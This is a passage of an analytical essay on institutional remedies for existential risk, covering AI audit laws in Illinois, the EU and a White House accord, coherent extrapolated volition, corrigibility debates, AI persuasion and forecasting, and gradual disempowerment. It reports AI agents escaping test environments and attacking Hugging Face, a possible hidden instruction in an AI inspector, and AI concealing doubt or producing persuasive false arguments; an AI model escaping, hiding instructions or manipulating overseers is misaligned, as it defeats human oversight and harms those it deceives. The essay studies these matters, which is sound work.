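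The clearest candidate for an effect of the Act is the cancellation of a motorway. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a relief road for the M4 near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. In 2019 Mark Drakeford, the first minister, cancelled it against the advice of a planning inspector. He said the cost was reason enough, and that he would have rejected the road because of the environmental damage even if the money had been available. The Act may have strengthened his case, but a first minister with an overstretched budget might have cancelled the road without it.

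In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill propose going much further. Governments would set up research institutes on the distant future and publish a "posterity impact assessment" of major bills, similar to the environmental assessment of a new road. A permanent assembly of randomly chosen citizens would advise on behalf of people not yet born. Eventually, one house of the legislature would represent future generations and share in making law.

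The first three proposals mainly supply information and advice, so they could easily end up like the intelligence market, whereas a legislative house could stop a bill. Choosing its members by lot would free them from worrying about re-election, but it would not give them a selfish reason to serve people born in 2200. One suggestion is to let a later house set their pensions according to how well their decisions turned out. That could encourage them to care about debt or pollution, but if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to cut their pensions, which is the same flaw that a bet on extinction has.

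These ideas also face the bootstrapping problem. A parliament would have to vote to create a house that could defeat its bills, and members of Israel's parliament did not tolerate even a commissioner who could delay bills.

### Making AI developers checkable

An advocate for future generations can respond only to dangers she hears about. AI developers know far more about their systems than officials do, and they can lose customers if bad news gets out. In Han's simulations, penalties achieved nothing when audits couldn't detect false reports. Several governments have begun to require or encourage developers to let others check their conduct.

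The strictest audit rule in the United States is in Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The act's main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, probably only a few developers. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains how the act will work.

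1. The company publishes a plan that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and what it will do if so.
2. Every year, an outside auditor checks whether the company has followed the plan.
3. The company publishes a summary with sensitive details removed. The state's emergency agency and attorney general receive the audit report too.
4. The company reports serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

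Illinois' attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) compares it with New York's law, which requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify.

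An audit of this kind can catch a company breaking its promises, but is much less likely to catch it promising too little, because the company writes the plan. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. The bill's sponsor in the Illinois House answered that accounting firms and small specialist companies could already do the work. TechNet has an interest in fewer audits, but its objection is sound, since it is easier to check whether a company ran a test than whether the test would have revealed a dangerous model.

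None of this was in force by early December 2026. According to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk starts on 1 January 2027. The requirements for plans, audits and incident reports start a year later. Lawmakers postponed the starting date from 2027 during the debate, a long delay in an industry that releases new models every few months.

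Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion. If officials detect one violation in ten, the expected fine is $150 million per violation. At the same detection rate, the expected Illinois penalty is $300,000, though one failure might count as several violations.

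Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August. In November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about agents that had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said both companies had reported incidents, but her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers do not always know what their agents are doing. Even with a reporting duty, companies cannot disclose incidents they haven't noticed.

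Lawyers also disagree about whether the European law covers models that are still in testing. A Commission official said it would not apply during tests, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* expects this reading to lead to legal disputes. Even if the Commission wins them, officials could act only after a model escaped. The Illinois law is better on this point because it requires companies' plans to also cover the risks of using a model internally.

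### An accord without an enforcer

The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a one-page accord with Donald Trump. Each agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

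The accord also leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves. It names no common auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs an auditing firm, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then be paid to approve them. Desai has an obvious interest in strict qualifications, since her firm sells accredited assessments, but readers can check the omission in the accord itself.

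After the accord, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, which makes it due around the start of February 2027.

| Rule | In force in early December 2026 | Still only promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
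| Illinois law | Nothing | Ban on false statements from January 2027, audits and incident reports from January 2028 |
| EU enforcement | Power to demand information, evaluate models, restrict access and fine | Any penalty for the 2026 incidents |
| White House accord | No legal duty | Outside audits, board oversight and shared standards |
| FRONTIER Act in Congress | Nothing | National rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |

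Federal legislation could still change the Illinois law. The FRONTIER Act, as two members of the House of Representatives introduced it in July, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas the Illinois law covers. On 19 November one of the two, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her version would also require audits when AI systems help to build their successors, but her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

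Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the chances of a stricter bill, but none of three speakers at a debate in Washington on 1 December expected a comprehensive law soon. One of them, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, said his state was still working out how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

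Such rules are easily blocked or weakened. Fiefia's own bill on advanced AI failed in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but replaced it in May 2026 with one that mostly requires companies to give notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Illinois also has a year in which its audit requirement could be weakened or removed.

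### Reports and decisions

Israel's commissioner probably changed decisions, because ministries that ignored him risked a delay. Wales's Act may have helped to stop a motorway. MetaDAO's markets determine what it does, but they have never governed anything like a virus laboratory. The American intelligence market and Finland's committee mostly produced forecasts and reports that decision-makers were free to ignore, and the Policy Analysis Market never produced any forecasts.

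The European rules have so far made AI developers answer questions, but nobody has shown that they made a developer delay or withdraw a model. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to slow down in 2026, before any American audit law had taken effect. The Commission could still use its power to restrict a model. If it did so over a developer's objections, it would be the first time a rule had overruled a company on this kind of decision.

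## Whether a well-designed AI could repair collective judgement

Reformers have had modest success in getting officials to listen to forecasts and to advocates for people not yet born. Some writers on AI have hoped that a machine could work out what people would want after careful thought and act on it, so that nobody would have to persuade a parliament first.

### Asking what people would want

Yudkowsky (2004) first stated this hope in full in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, five years before the dispute on LessWrong. He starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

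A superintelligent AI would predict what everybody would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed. Suppose Fred hates Steve and has decided to kill him, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by his decision once his hatred faded. The AI would not treat the murder as something Fred really wants.

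The AI's predictions of people's wishes may be uncertain, contradictory, or so far from a person's present outlook that she could not understand them. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act more cautiously in each case, and to be much readier to prevent something people would regret than to impose something they could not yet understand. It would consider how strong and clear a wish was as well as how many people held it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down.

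A well-designed AI would avoid several of the failures that make societies neglect existential risk. Twenty states would not have to agree on who pays for a virus detector, because the AI could act on what all their citizens want. It would also give future generations as much weight as people alive today would give them on reflection, which is probably more than those people give them when they vote.

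A good design might even ease the race to build AI. Yudkowsky wanted to give people no reason to fight over the AI's goals, so he imagined al-Qaeda programmers advising an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. Telling him to obey the Koran would be useless, since he would refuse. They would do better to suggest a method that could correct even a badly mistaken builder, such as consulting what all humanity would want on reflection. Yudkowsky thought he should take that advice himself. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, if every team planned to build the same AI and believed the others would too, there would be no enmity between them and each would choose complete safety.

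Yudkowsky thought choosing good goals would be hard, but less hard than designing an AI that would not wipe out humanity. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The proposal was only a starting point, which the AI could replace if people would want something else on reflection. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary by Yudkowsky and other contributors, recommends the proposal only to someone extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets.

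The independence thesis implies that making every individual wiser does not settle how to combine their wishes. Three board members with consistent views can still reach contradictory conclusions by voting, so the AI needs an aggregation rule, and different rules may give different answers. Yudkowsky expected a decent first rule to find a better one, but he conceded that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final rules, and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

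### How old mistakes could reach a new machine

Critics of the strong hope can point out that the people who make that decision will work for a company or a government, with the incentives that come with the job.

1. Existing institutions choose an AI's goals, decide who may use it and judge whether it is safe.
2. Their members make mistakes about facts and values, including some that nobody around them recognises.
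3. A mistake about the goals changes what the AI tries to do. A mistake about its use can turn a sound AI to a bad purpose, and a mistaken safety test can let either problem through.
4. The AI can correct these mistakes only if it recognises them, has the power to act, and people can tell a correction from a malfunction.
5. Whether it meets those conditions depends largely on the institutions that built it.
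6. A well-designed AI therefore needs fairly good institutions to begin with, and cannot simply replace them.

Testing does not solve the problem if the testers think like the designers. Suppose one design in five has a serious flaw in its goals, and a test passes every sound design but only 30% of the flawed ones. About 7% of the designs that pass will be flawed. Now suppose half of the flaws come from an assumption the testers share, so they miss all of those but catch the others as often as before. The share of passing designs that are flawed doubles to about 14%.

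Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI on LessWrong since its early days, has done the most to develop the part of the argument that concerns values. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Wei Dai, 2019) claims that a good long-term future depends on correctly answering hard philosophical questions that nobody has answered yet. Dai could think of a handful of ways to do this with AI. Programmers could give the AI the answers or a method for doing philosophy. The AI could learn philosophical reasoning from people, or consult simulations of them. Humanity could stop developing new technology for thousands or millions of years while it worked on these questions. Or AIs could remain open to correction by their users, enough of whom would care about getting philosophy right.

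Each of these could fail because of ordinary institutional problems. Nobody has a tested method for doing philosophy, and a company racing its competitors has little reason to wait for one. A thousand-year pause would need every country to cooperate, and AI developers have so far paused only for weeks. An AI that takes correction from its users is only as careful as they are, and cautious users may lose out to bold ones.

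One reader called this an argument from lack of imagination, since it rests on the routes that Wei Dai and a few others had thought of. Wei Dai replied that repeated failure to find an easy route is at least some evidence that none exists. That seems fair, though the evidence is weak when so few people have looked. Another reader asked how much philosophy a good future needs, as opposed to the best possible one. Wei Dai accepted a significant chance that people would get lucky and need less than he feared, but did not want to rely on it.

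One unanswered question, raised on LessWrong, is whether it would be wrong to switch off a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to feel, and whether saving the game first would make a difference if nobody plans to start it again. Human instincts offer little help because they developed among other humans and animals. Such questions are less remote than they sound, because an AI company might have to settle similar ones about its own products, knowing that one of the answers would cost it a great deal of money.

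Values that people hold confidently may also be wrong. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad examine arguments that use the evolutionary origins of human values to cast doubt on them, and conclude that these arguments raise problems even for stating what an AI should be aligned with. If people care about their own group mainly because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce, it is unclear whether an AI should copy that preference or correct it.

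### Would a good enough AI notice?

One could reply that a sufficiently capable AI would find its makers' mistakes. Makers do not always pass on their errors. People with poor eyesight can build good telescopes, and AI systems have solved mathematical problems that their programmers could not. Moral views have also improved. Yudkowsky observes that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and he wanted an AI to discover which of today's normal practices will someday look as bad as slavery does now.

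In these cases, as in the training that worked on individuals, somebody could find out who was right. Fred can open the box, and a mathematician can check a proof. An AI that disagreed with its makers about whether a virus spreads through the air could propose an experiment. But no experiment would settle whether shutting down the game was murder. If the AI disagreed with its makers about that, its answer would look wrong to them whether it was right or they had built it badly.

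Developers might train an AI not to disagree with people. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* points out that philosophers have not settled what values are, so a competent thinker should have some doubt about whether serving human wishes is always right. But developers who reward an AI for loyalty may teach it to suppress or conceal that doubt. A reader replied that developers could divide the work among several systems. One could do philosophical research without having any goals, another could use the results to advise people, and others could follow instructions. That is a good answer to the worry about training, but people would still decide whether to follow the advice, and American intelligence agencies ignored a prediction market that was fairly accurate.

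Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended the more hopeful view in an exchange under Wei Dai's 2019 essay. He thought developers could build "corrigible" AIs, which help people correct them, and that careful overseers could then work on the philosophy with an AI's help. Wei Dai answered that the AI's questions might distort the overseers' values, because a very capable system could produce arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. He also feared that control over such AIs would give the overseers enormous and corrupting power. Shah said people already faced most of these dangers without AI, and that an AI could hold back risky questions until people understood the danger better.

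They also disagreed about how AI would affect the pace of technology and philosophy. Wei Dai expected it to advance technology faster, because businesses pay far more for it. Shah suspected that the gap might narrow, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and a machine might have more room to improve there. He admitted that his intuitions were fragile. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, an essay from a later series on alignment, treats that ability as an aim in its own right, which may be wise if Wei Dai is right about what businesses pay for.

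Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that leaders are unlikely to release an AI while it has an obvious fault, but may well release one with a fault they do not understand. He concludes that fixing obvious faults can make matters worse by bringing forward the release of a system whose hidden faults remain.

The premise that obvious faults will stop a company is doubtful. A reader pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler". OpenAI's pauses in 2026 fit Wei Dai's account better, since they followed incidents that nobody could miss. Together, the two cases suggest that visible faults sometimes stop a company, but they give no reason to expect that hidden ones will. *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* suggests telling leaders that hidden faults probably exist,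 which may be the easiest remedy. It also expresses the hope that AI advisers will one day explain these faults, but notes that this again requires AI that is good at philosophy.

The reply works well for factual mistakes that somebody can check but poorly for mistakes about values. It also leaves open who should hold the power to correct the AI. Another reader of Wei Dai's essay observed that making an AI corrigible shifts the alignment problem to whatever system controls it. A safety board with a brilliant and obedient AI adviser could still approve the experiment for the same reasons as before.

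### A machine that drafts group statements

AI could help in less ambitious ways. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker, Jarrett and colleagues tested a system they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in Britain used it to discuss divisive political questions.

1. Each member privately wrote down an opinion.
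2. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose the most promising ones.
4. Members rated the drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revised the statement in light of the criticisms, and the members judged it again.

Across the experiments, 5,734 people took part, and participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Agreement among group members rose by about eight percentage points on average during the process. The revised statements gave noticeable weight to the critics' views rather than only repeating the majority's. An online citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population produced similar results.

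The procedure resembles the cure for an information cascade, since everybody writes before hearing anyone else. It is hard to say how much of the benefit came from that rule and how much from the language model. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result does not show that the machine mediates better than a skilled professional. More importantly, the machine looks for statements that people will endorse, and it did not check facts. If every member of a safety board wrongly believes that a filter works, the machine will find agreement on that false belief. No official had to act on what the groups wrote, either.

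A larger exercise followed in early 2025, when nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on each other's ideas for the area's future. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit helped summarise the results. More than 2,000 of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. Knowing this is useful to a county planner, though most of those ideas did not require anyone to give up much.

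Public distrust may limit these tools. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey experiment in Germany in which people were less willing to take part in a discussion if AI would run it, and expected its quality to be worse. If the people who stay away differ from those who take part, even a fair summary of the discussion could misrepresent the public.

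### Forecasts at almost no cost

AI has also approached the accuracy of the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests language models and people on the same questions about future events. It uses a version of the Brier score in which lower scores are better and always answering 50% gets 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model 0.101. If the trend continued, it expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. In an open contest on the forecasting site Metaculus that summer, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth, ahead of most human entrants.

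A forecaster can be useful without being the best in the world if it costs little to run. Officials might ask about far more combinations of events than human traders could cover, a problem the designers of the Policy Analysis Market had to plan for. A language model can estimate the probabilities of thousands of combinations overnight, including the chance of a laboratory accident under each of ten safety rules.

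Language models can also help people forecast. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park, Karger and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 991 participants an assistant instructed to reason like a superforecaster. These people were about a quarter more accurate than a comparison group whose weaker assistant offered no forecasts. An assistant told to be overconfident and neglect base rates helped about as much. Perhaps any conversation that made people think longer was useful, or perhaps they used the facts and ignored the bad advice. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence that people had learned to recognise good reasoning.

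A board should also be careful about treating agreement among five models as five independent opinions. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters err independently, so it offers little support for relying on a majority of such models. Models also get no more feedback on extinction forecasts than people do, so even a model that beat every superforecaster on next month's news would not have earned much trust in its forecasts for 2100.

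### The best persuader available

AI can change minds for the better. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that responded to the evidence they gave for it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A fact-checker judged almost all of a sample of the chatbot's claims to be true. These results are impressive, given how little warnings and lectures had achieved against confirmation bias.

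The researchers had told that chatbot to argue for the truth, but other people could tell it to argue for something else. Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

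People who are good at arguing no longer seem to have an advantage over AI. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people sometimes tell researchers they have changed their minds when they have not.

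Developing an AI that persuades people is easier than developing one that protects them from persuasion. The developer of a persuasive AI can check within minutes whether the listener now agrees or has paid. Developing a protective AI requires distinguishing manipulation from good advice, often on subjects where experts disagree. Quick feedback made training effective for humans, and here it gives developers of persuasive AI an advantage.

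This makes Wei Dai's worry about persuasive but mistaken arguments much less speculative than it was in 2019. It also affects safety boards, because a laboratory that wants permission for an experiment can pay for the best available advocate, while the people an escape would harm will not hire one. Courts deal with this kind of imbalance by giving the other side a lawyer and a right to see the documents. Boards could do the same, but they would need a rule requiring it, and a more intelligent adviser would not provide that rule.

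### Answers that nobody shares

Even accurate AI can weaken the process by which a society learns. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes believing something because a reliable source says it from understanding the reasons for it. A society needs both, because someone has to check each claim and no one can check them all. Language models pass on information whose reasons people worked out earlier. Hila argues that if experts come to rely on these models instead of understanding their own subjects, fewer people will be able to tell when the information is wrong. He proposes norms for individual users and organisations, and legal norms where necessary.

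His argument is philosophical and does not measure how much understanding people have lost, but there is some evidence of a related loss. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, studied Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity had fallen by about 25% compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. A programmer who asks a chatbot may get a better answer sooner, but other programmers cannot read or correct it. Public answers are a public good, but each user saves time by no longer contributing them.

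Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, yet the range of topics scientists studied shrank by almost 5%. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so it probably does not explain the whole difference in output. AI tools may also draw scientists towards questions with plenty of data. A narrower search is the danger in Zollman's model, where every researcher sensibly drops the same promising treatment.

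In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) expects these problems to grow once AI agents do research themselves. Human scientists review each other's work partly to keep a good reputation, but this incentive is weaker for an agent that its operator can copy or replace at any time. Agents that seem independent may also run on the same model and repeat its mistakes. Törnberg suggests making operators earn the right to publish by reviewing other work. He also suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and model families, and having each record a judgement before seeing the others' judgements.

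These remedies for group failures are old, but whether they work on machines is an open question. Törnberg proposes giving matched populations of agents different rules and comparing the results. He describes a journal for AI researchers, MoltJournal, where people could try this. He thinks aligning each model separately will not be enough, and cites the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They were supposed to work alone, but they divided up the tasks and developed their own conventions.

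### Institutions that stop needing people

Better beliefs will not protect people if institutions lose their reasons to treat people well. Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies treat people tolerably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI fills those roles better and more cheaply, each institution will have a reason to use it and will need people less.

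Losing influence in one area would make it harder for people to keep it in another. People who earn less have less money to influence politics, and a government that collects its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. States that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since rulers who do not need to tax their citizens often give them less say. In the worst case, people permanently lose their influence over the future, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody intended it and nobody died at first.

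The argument is conceptual, and its weakest step is the inference that people who lose their economic value will also lose their political power. Voters who saw the danger coming could spread the ownership of AI widely while they still had power. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners and children, who produce little, but those governments still need most of their citizens, so this is weak evidence about a world where governments need almost none. Oil-rich Norway is a better counterexample, though it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil.

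If Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right, an aligned AI could speed up the decline. An AI that faithfully serves a ministry helps the ministry do without staff, including those who might refuse an order or report an accident. Arkhipov and Petrov mattered because the Soviet armed forces needed people in their positions.

### Tools that change what people gain

Chatbots that argue honestly, group statements and forecasts all improve beliefs, which helps a board that wants the right answer but doesn't have it. They do little if the board already knows the danger and expects other people to bear it, though a public forecast may embarrass members who ignore it.

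Other tools could change incentives. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend speeding up work on AI that helps people negotiate, make agreements and verify compliance, as well as AI that helps them reason. An AI inspector might read everything in two rival laboratories and report only whether each had kept its promise. The laboratories could delete the AI after each visit so that it would not retain their trade secrets, as a human inspector would.

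Such an inspector would make restraint easier to enforce. In the laboratory race where each side gains by racing whatever the other does, a fine of 20 with a 5% chance of detection did not deter racing. If AI inspection raised that chance above 10%, the expected fine would exceed 2. Each laboratory would then do better to hold back, even if it did not trust its rival and its scientists and their beliefs stayed the same.

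The laboratories would still have to agree to let the AI inspector in, and each would want to know who built it. If one laboratory built it, the other would suspect a hidden instruction to overlook certain files. A foreign laboratory would have the same suspicion about an inspector built by a government. The laboratories would need a third party to test the inspector, with enough access to find a hidden flaw and no stake in who wins the race.

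## The case for and against making institutional reform a priority

The case for giving institutional reform priority depends on how much more it would achieve than other work the same people could do. For example, setting up a third party that rival laboratories trusted to test an AI inspector would take years. The people doing this could instead work on vaccines, make one kind of AI safer, or teach officials to reason better.

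### One reform for many dangers

Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, make the broadest case for reform. They observe that people who study catastrophes mostly ask which dangers are likely and how to prevent each one. They think a society's ability to pool information and act on it helps with many different dangers, just as a balancing pole helps a tightrope walker with both a gust of wind and a twitch of the body. In a pandemic, for example, governments have to set policy, scientists have to share results and ordinary people have to change how they live, and much of the same ability would help after a nuclear war.

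Institutional reform would also help with dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Before 1974, no government could have funded a project to save the ozone layer from CFCs, because nobody knew that CFCs threatened it. But scientific journals and academies already existed and could spread the warning when it came.

One objection is that targeted work on a single risk may do more good than institutional reform. Suppose five known dangers each carry a 1% risk of extinction this century. A project that cuts one of them by 30% lowers the total risk by about 0.3 percentage points. A general reform does better only if it cuts all five by more than 6%. If unknown dangers add another 5% and the reform works equally well on them, it only needs to cut each risk by more than 3%.

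Yang and Sandberg do not estimate how large a cut in risk to expect. They acknowledge that most of the research they draw on concerns routine tasks such as brainstorming and medical diagnosis. They also say there is a consensus that how a group works matters more than its members' skill, but some psychologists dispute that finding. Their most vivid example is a contest to find ten weather balloons placed around the United States. The winning team found them all within nine hours by paying both the finders and the people who recruited them. Yang and Sandberg suggest that a similar scheme could find people who carry a dangerous pathogen. That is possible, but carriers, unlike balloons, may hide from the people looking for them or infect them.

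When a danger has a cheap remedy, a targeted project is probably better than institutional reform. The asteroid survey needed a few million dollars a year and one willing agency, and reforming American government in general would have been a very roundabout way to get it. The case for reform is stronger when a targeted project only helps if institutions use its results. For example, a new method for detecting engineered viruses achieves little if the laboratories that most need it can refuse it.

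Reforms can also outlast the people who made them, whereas a trained official takes her skill with her when she retires. This is an advantage only if the reform is good, because a bad rule can last just as long. Suppose a good reform costs ten times as much as a course for officials and brings the same benefit each year, but the course's benefit lasts only one year. If parliament has a 5% chance of repealing the reform in any year, it will last 20 years on average and be twice as good value as the course. If the chance is 20%, it will last five years on average and be half as good value. The Montreal Protocol has lasted since 1987, but Israel's commissioner for future generations lasted a single term.

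### Small fixes and support for large ones

Some behavioural scientists go further and argue that remedies aimed at individuals can get in the way of reform. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2022) criticise their own years of work on "nudges", small changes to how a choice is presented, such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. They call this way of thinking the i-frame, which means looking for the cause of a problem in individuals. The s-frame means looking for it in the system of rules and institutions.

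Nick Chater and George Loewenstein now think the i-frame, which tries to solve social problems by changing individual behavior, has achieved little. Nudges reported in academic journals raised take-up of the encouraged behavior by an average of 8.7 percentage points. Across all 126 trials run by two large American nudge units, covering 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. Selective publication explained about 70% of the gap. Even a nudge that changes behavior can have little effect on the underlying problem. When Swiss electricity customers were put on a more expensive green tariff unless they opted out, over 85% of households kept it for years, but the supplier mostly reassigned green electricity that it would have produced anyway.

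Chater and Loewenstein are more worried that small fixes draw support away from large ones. Loewenstein and two colleagues found that people who heard about a possible green energy nudge became less supportive of a carbon tax. In a Japanese experiment, households randomly chosen to report what they had done to save energy were also less supportive of a carbon tax. Companies can exploit this. The oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, and nearly 300,000 people completed its online calculator in 2004.

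Zhao and Chen (2023), in *i-Frame interventions enhance s-frame interventions*, reply that there is no solid evidence that individual and systemic measures generally compete. They cite an analysis of many studies that found no consistent tendency for one environmentally friendly act to encourage or discourage others. They also note that support for other environmental charges grew in Britain after shops began charging for plastic bags. This example supports their argument less than it seems to, because a compulsory charge is itself a change in the rules.

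They argue more convincingly that a reform can fail if nobody helps people follow it. Vancouver banned food waste from rubbish bins in 2015, but years later people were still putting a lot of it in the rubbish. Moving compost bins closer to people's doors, or making the signs easier to read, substantially increased composting.

The evidence suggests that small fixes sometimes displace large ones, but the effect is small and not inevitable. An analysis that Chater and Loewenstein themselves cite found only a small negative effect on support for policies. In Loewenstein's experiments, support for the carbon tax rose when people learned how little the nudge would do. Raimi (2022) thinks advocates can avoid the problem by promoting acts that matter, being accurate about how much they achieve and presenting them as steps towards a larger goal. In a later reply to critics, Chater and Loewenstein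 argue that nudging originally appealed to people because it promised to avoid ordinary regulation. That appeal would give some politicians a reason to treat it as a substitute.

None of this is direct evidence about teaching people to reason. A nudge usually leaves a person's reasoning unchanged and arranges the choice so that her habits do less harm, so the 1.4% figure is weak evidence about the effect of a course in critical thinking. The experiments on displacement also concerned energy. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who take a reasoning course become less willing to support laboratory inspections.

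Chater and Loewenstein also explain why individual remedies tend to have better evidence. A researcher can send different letters to thousands of randomly chosen taxpayers, but cannot give half a country a different legal system. Anyone who accepts only randomised trials will therefore find evidence for training and very little for reform, even if reform works better. This warning is fair, but the evidence for reform is still missing, and Chater and Loewenstein accept that many reforms fail or backfire.

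In their 2025 research agenda, they therefore ask behavioural scientists to study how to design reforms, introduce them and explain them to the public. One promising finding is that people often get used to new rules faster than they expect. Compulsory seat belts and smoking bans met fierce opposition that soon faded. In a laboratory market, participants opposed a congestion charge until they had experienced its benefits. A government could therefore introduce an unpopular rule for a trial period. Trials suit existential risk less well, because people would not notice that inspections had prevented a pandemic the way drivers notice a shorter queue.

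### Little time and little influence

Reform may also be too slow. Governments took thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs to agree on a treaty, and Illinois will not require audits of AI developers until 2028. If AI could threaten humanity within about three years, few large reforms would be ready. Hertwig (2023) argues in *The real cause of our complicity* that digital platforms can change their algorithms overnight while regulators take years to respond, so people need skills to protect themselves in the meantime. Such skills work against misleading news, but none will protect a citizen from an engineered virus that somebody else releases.

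The timing objection applies at least as strongly to improving the public's reasoning. A critical thinking class takes a semester, and a country would need decades to teach everybody. The objection favours measures that can change decisions soon, such as a safety technique that a developer can use next month.

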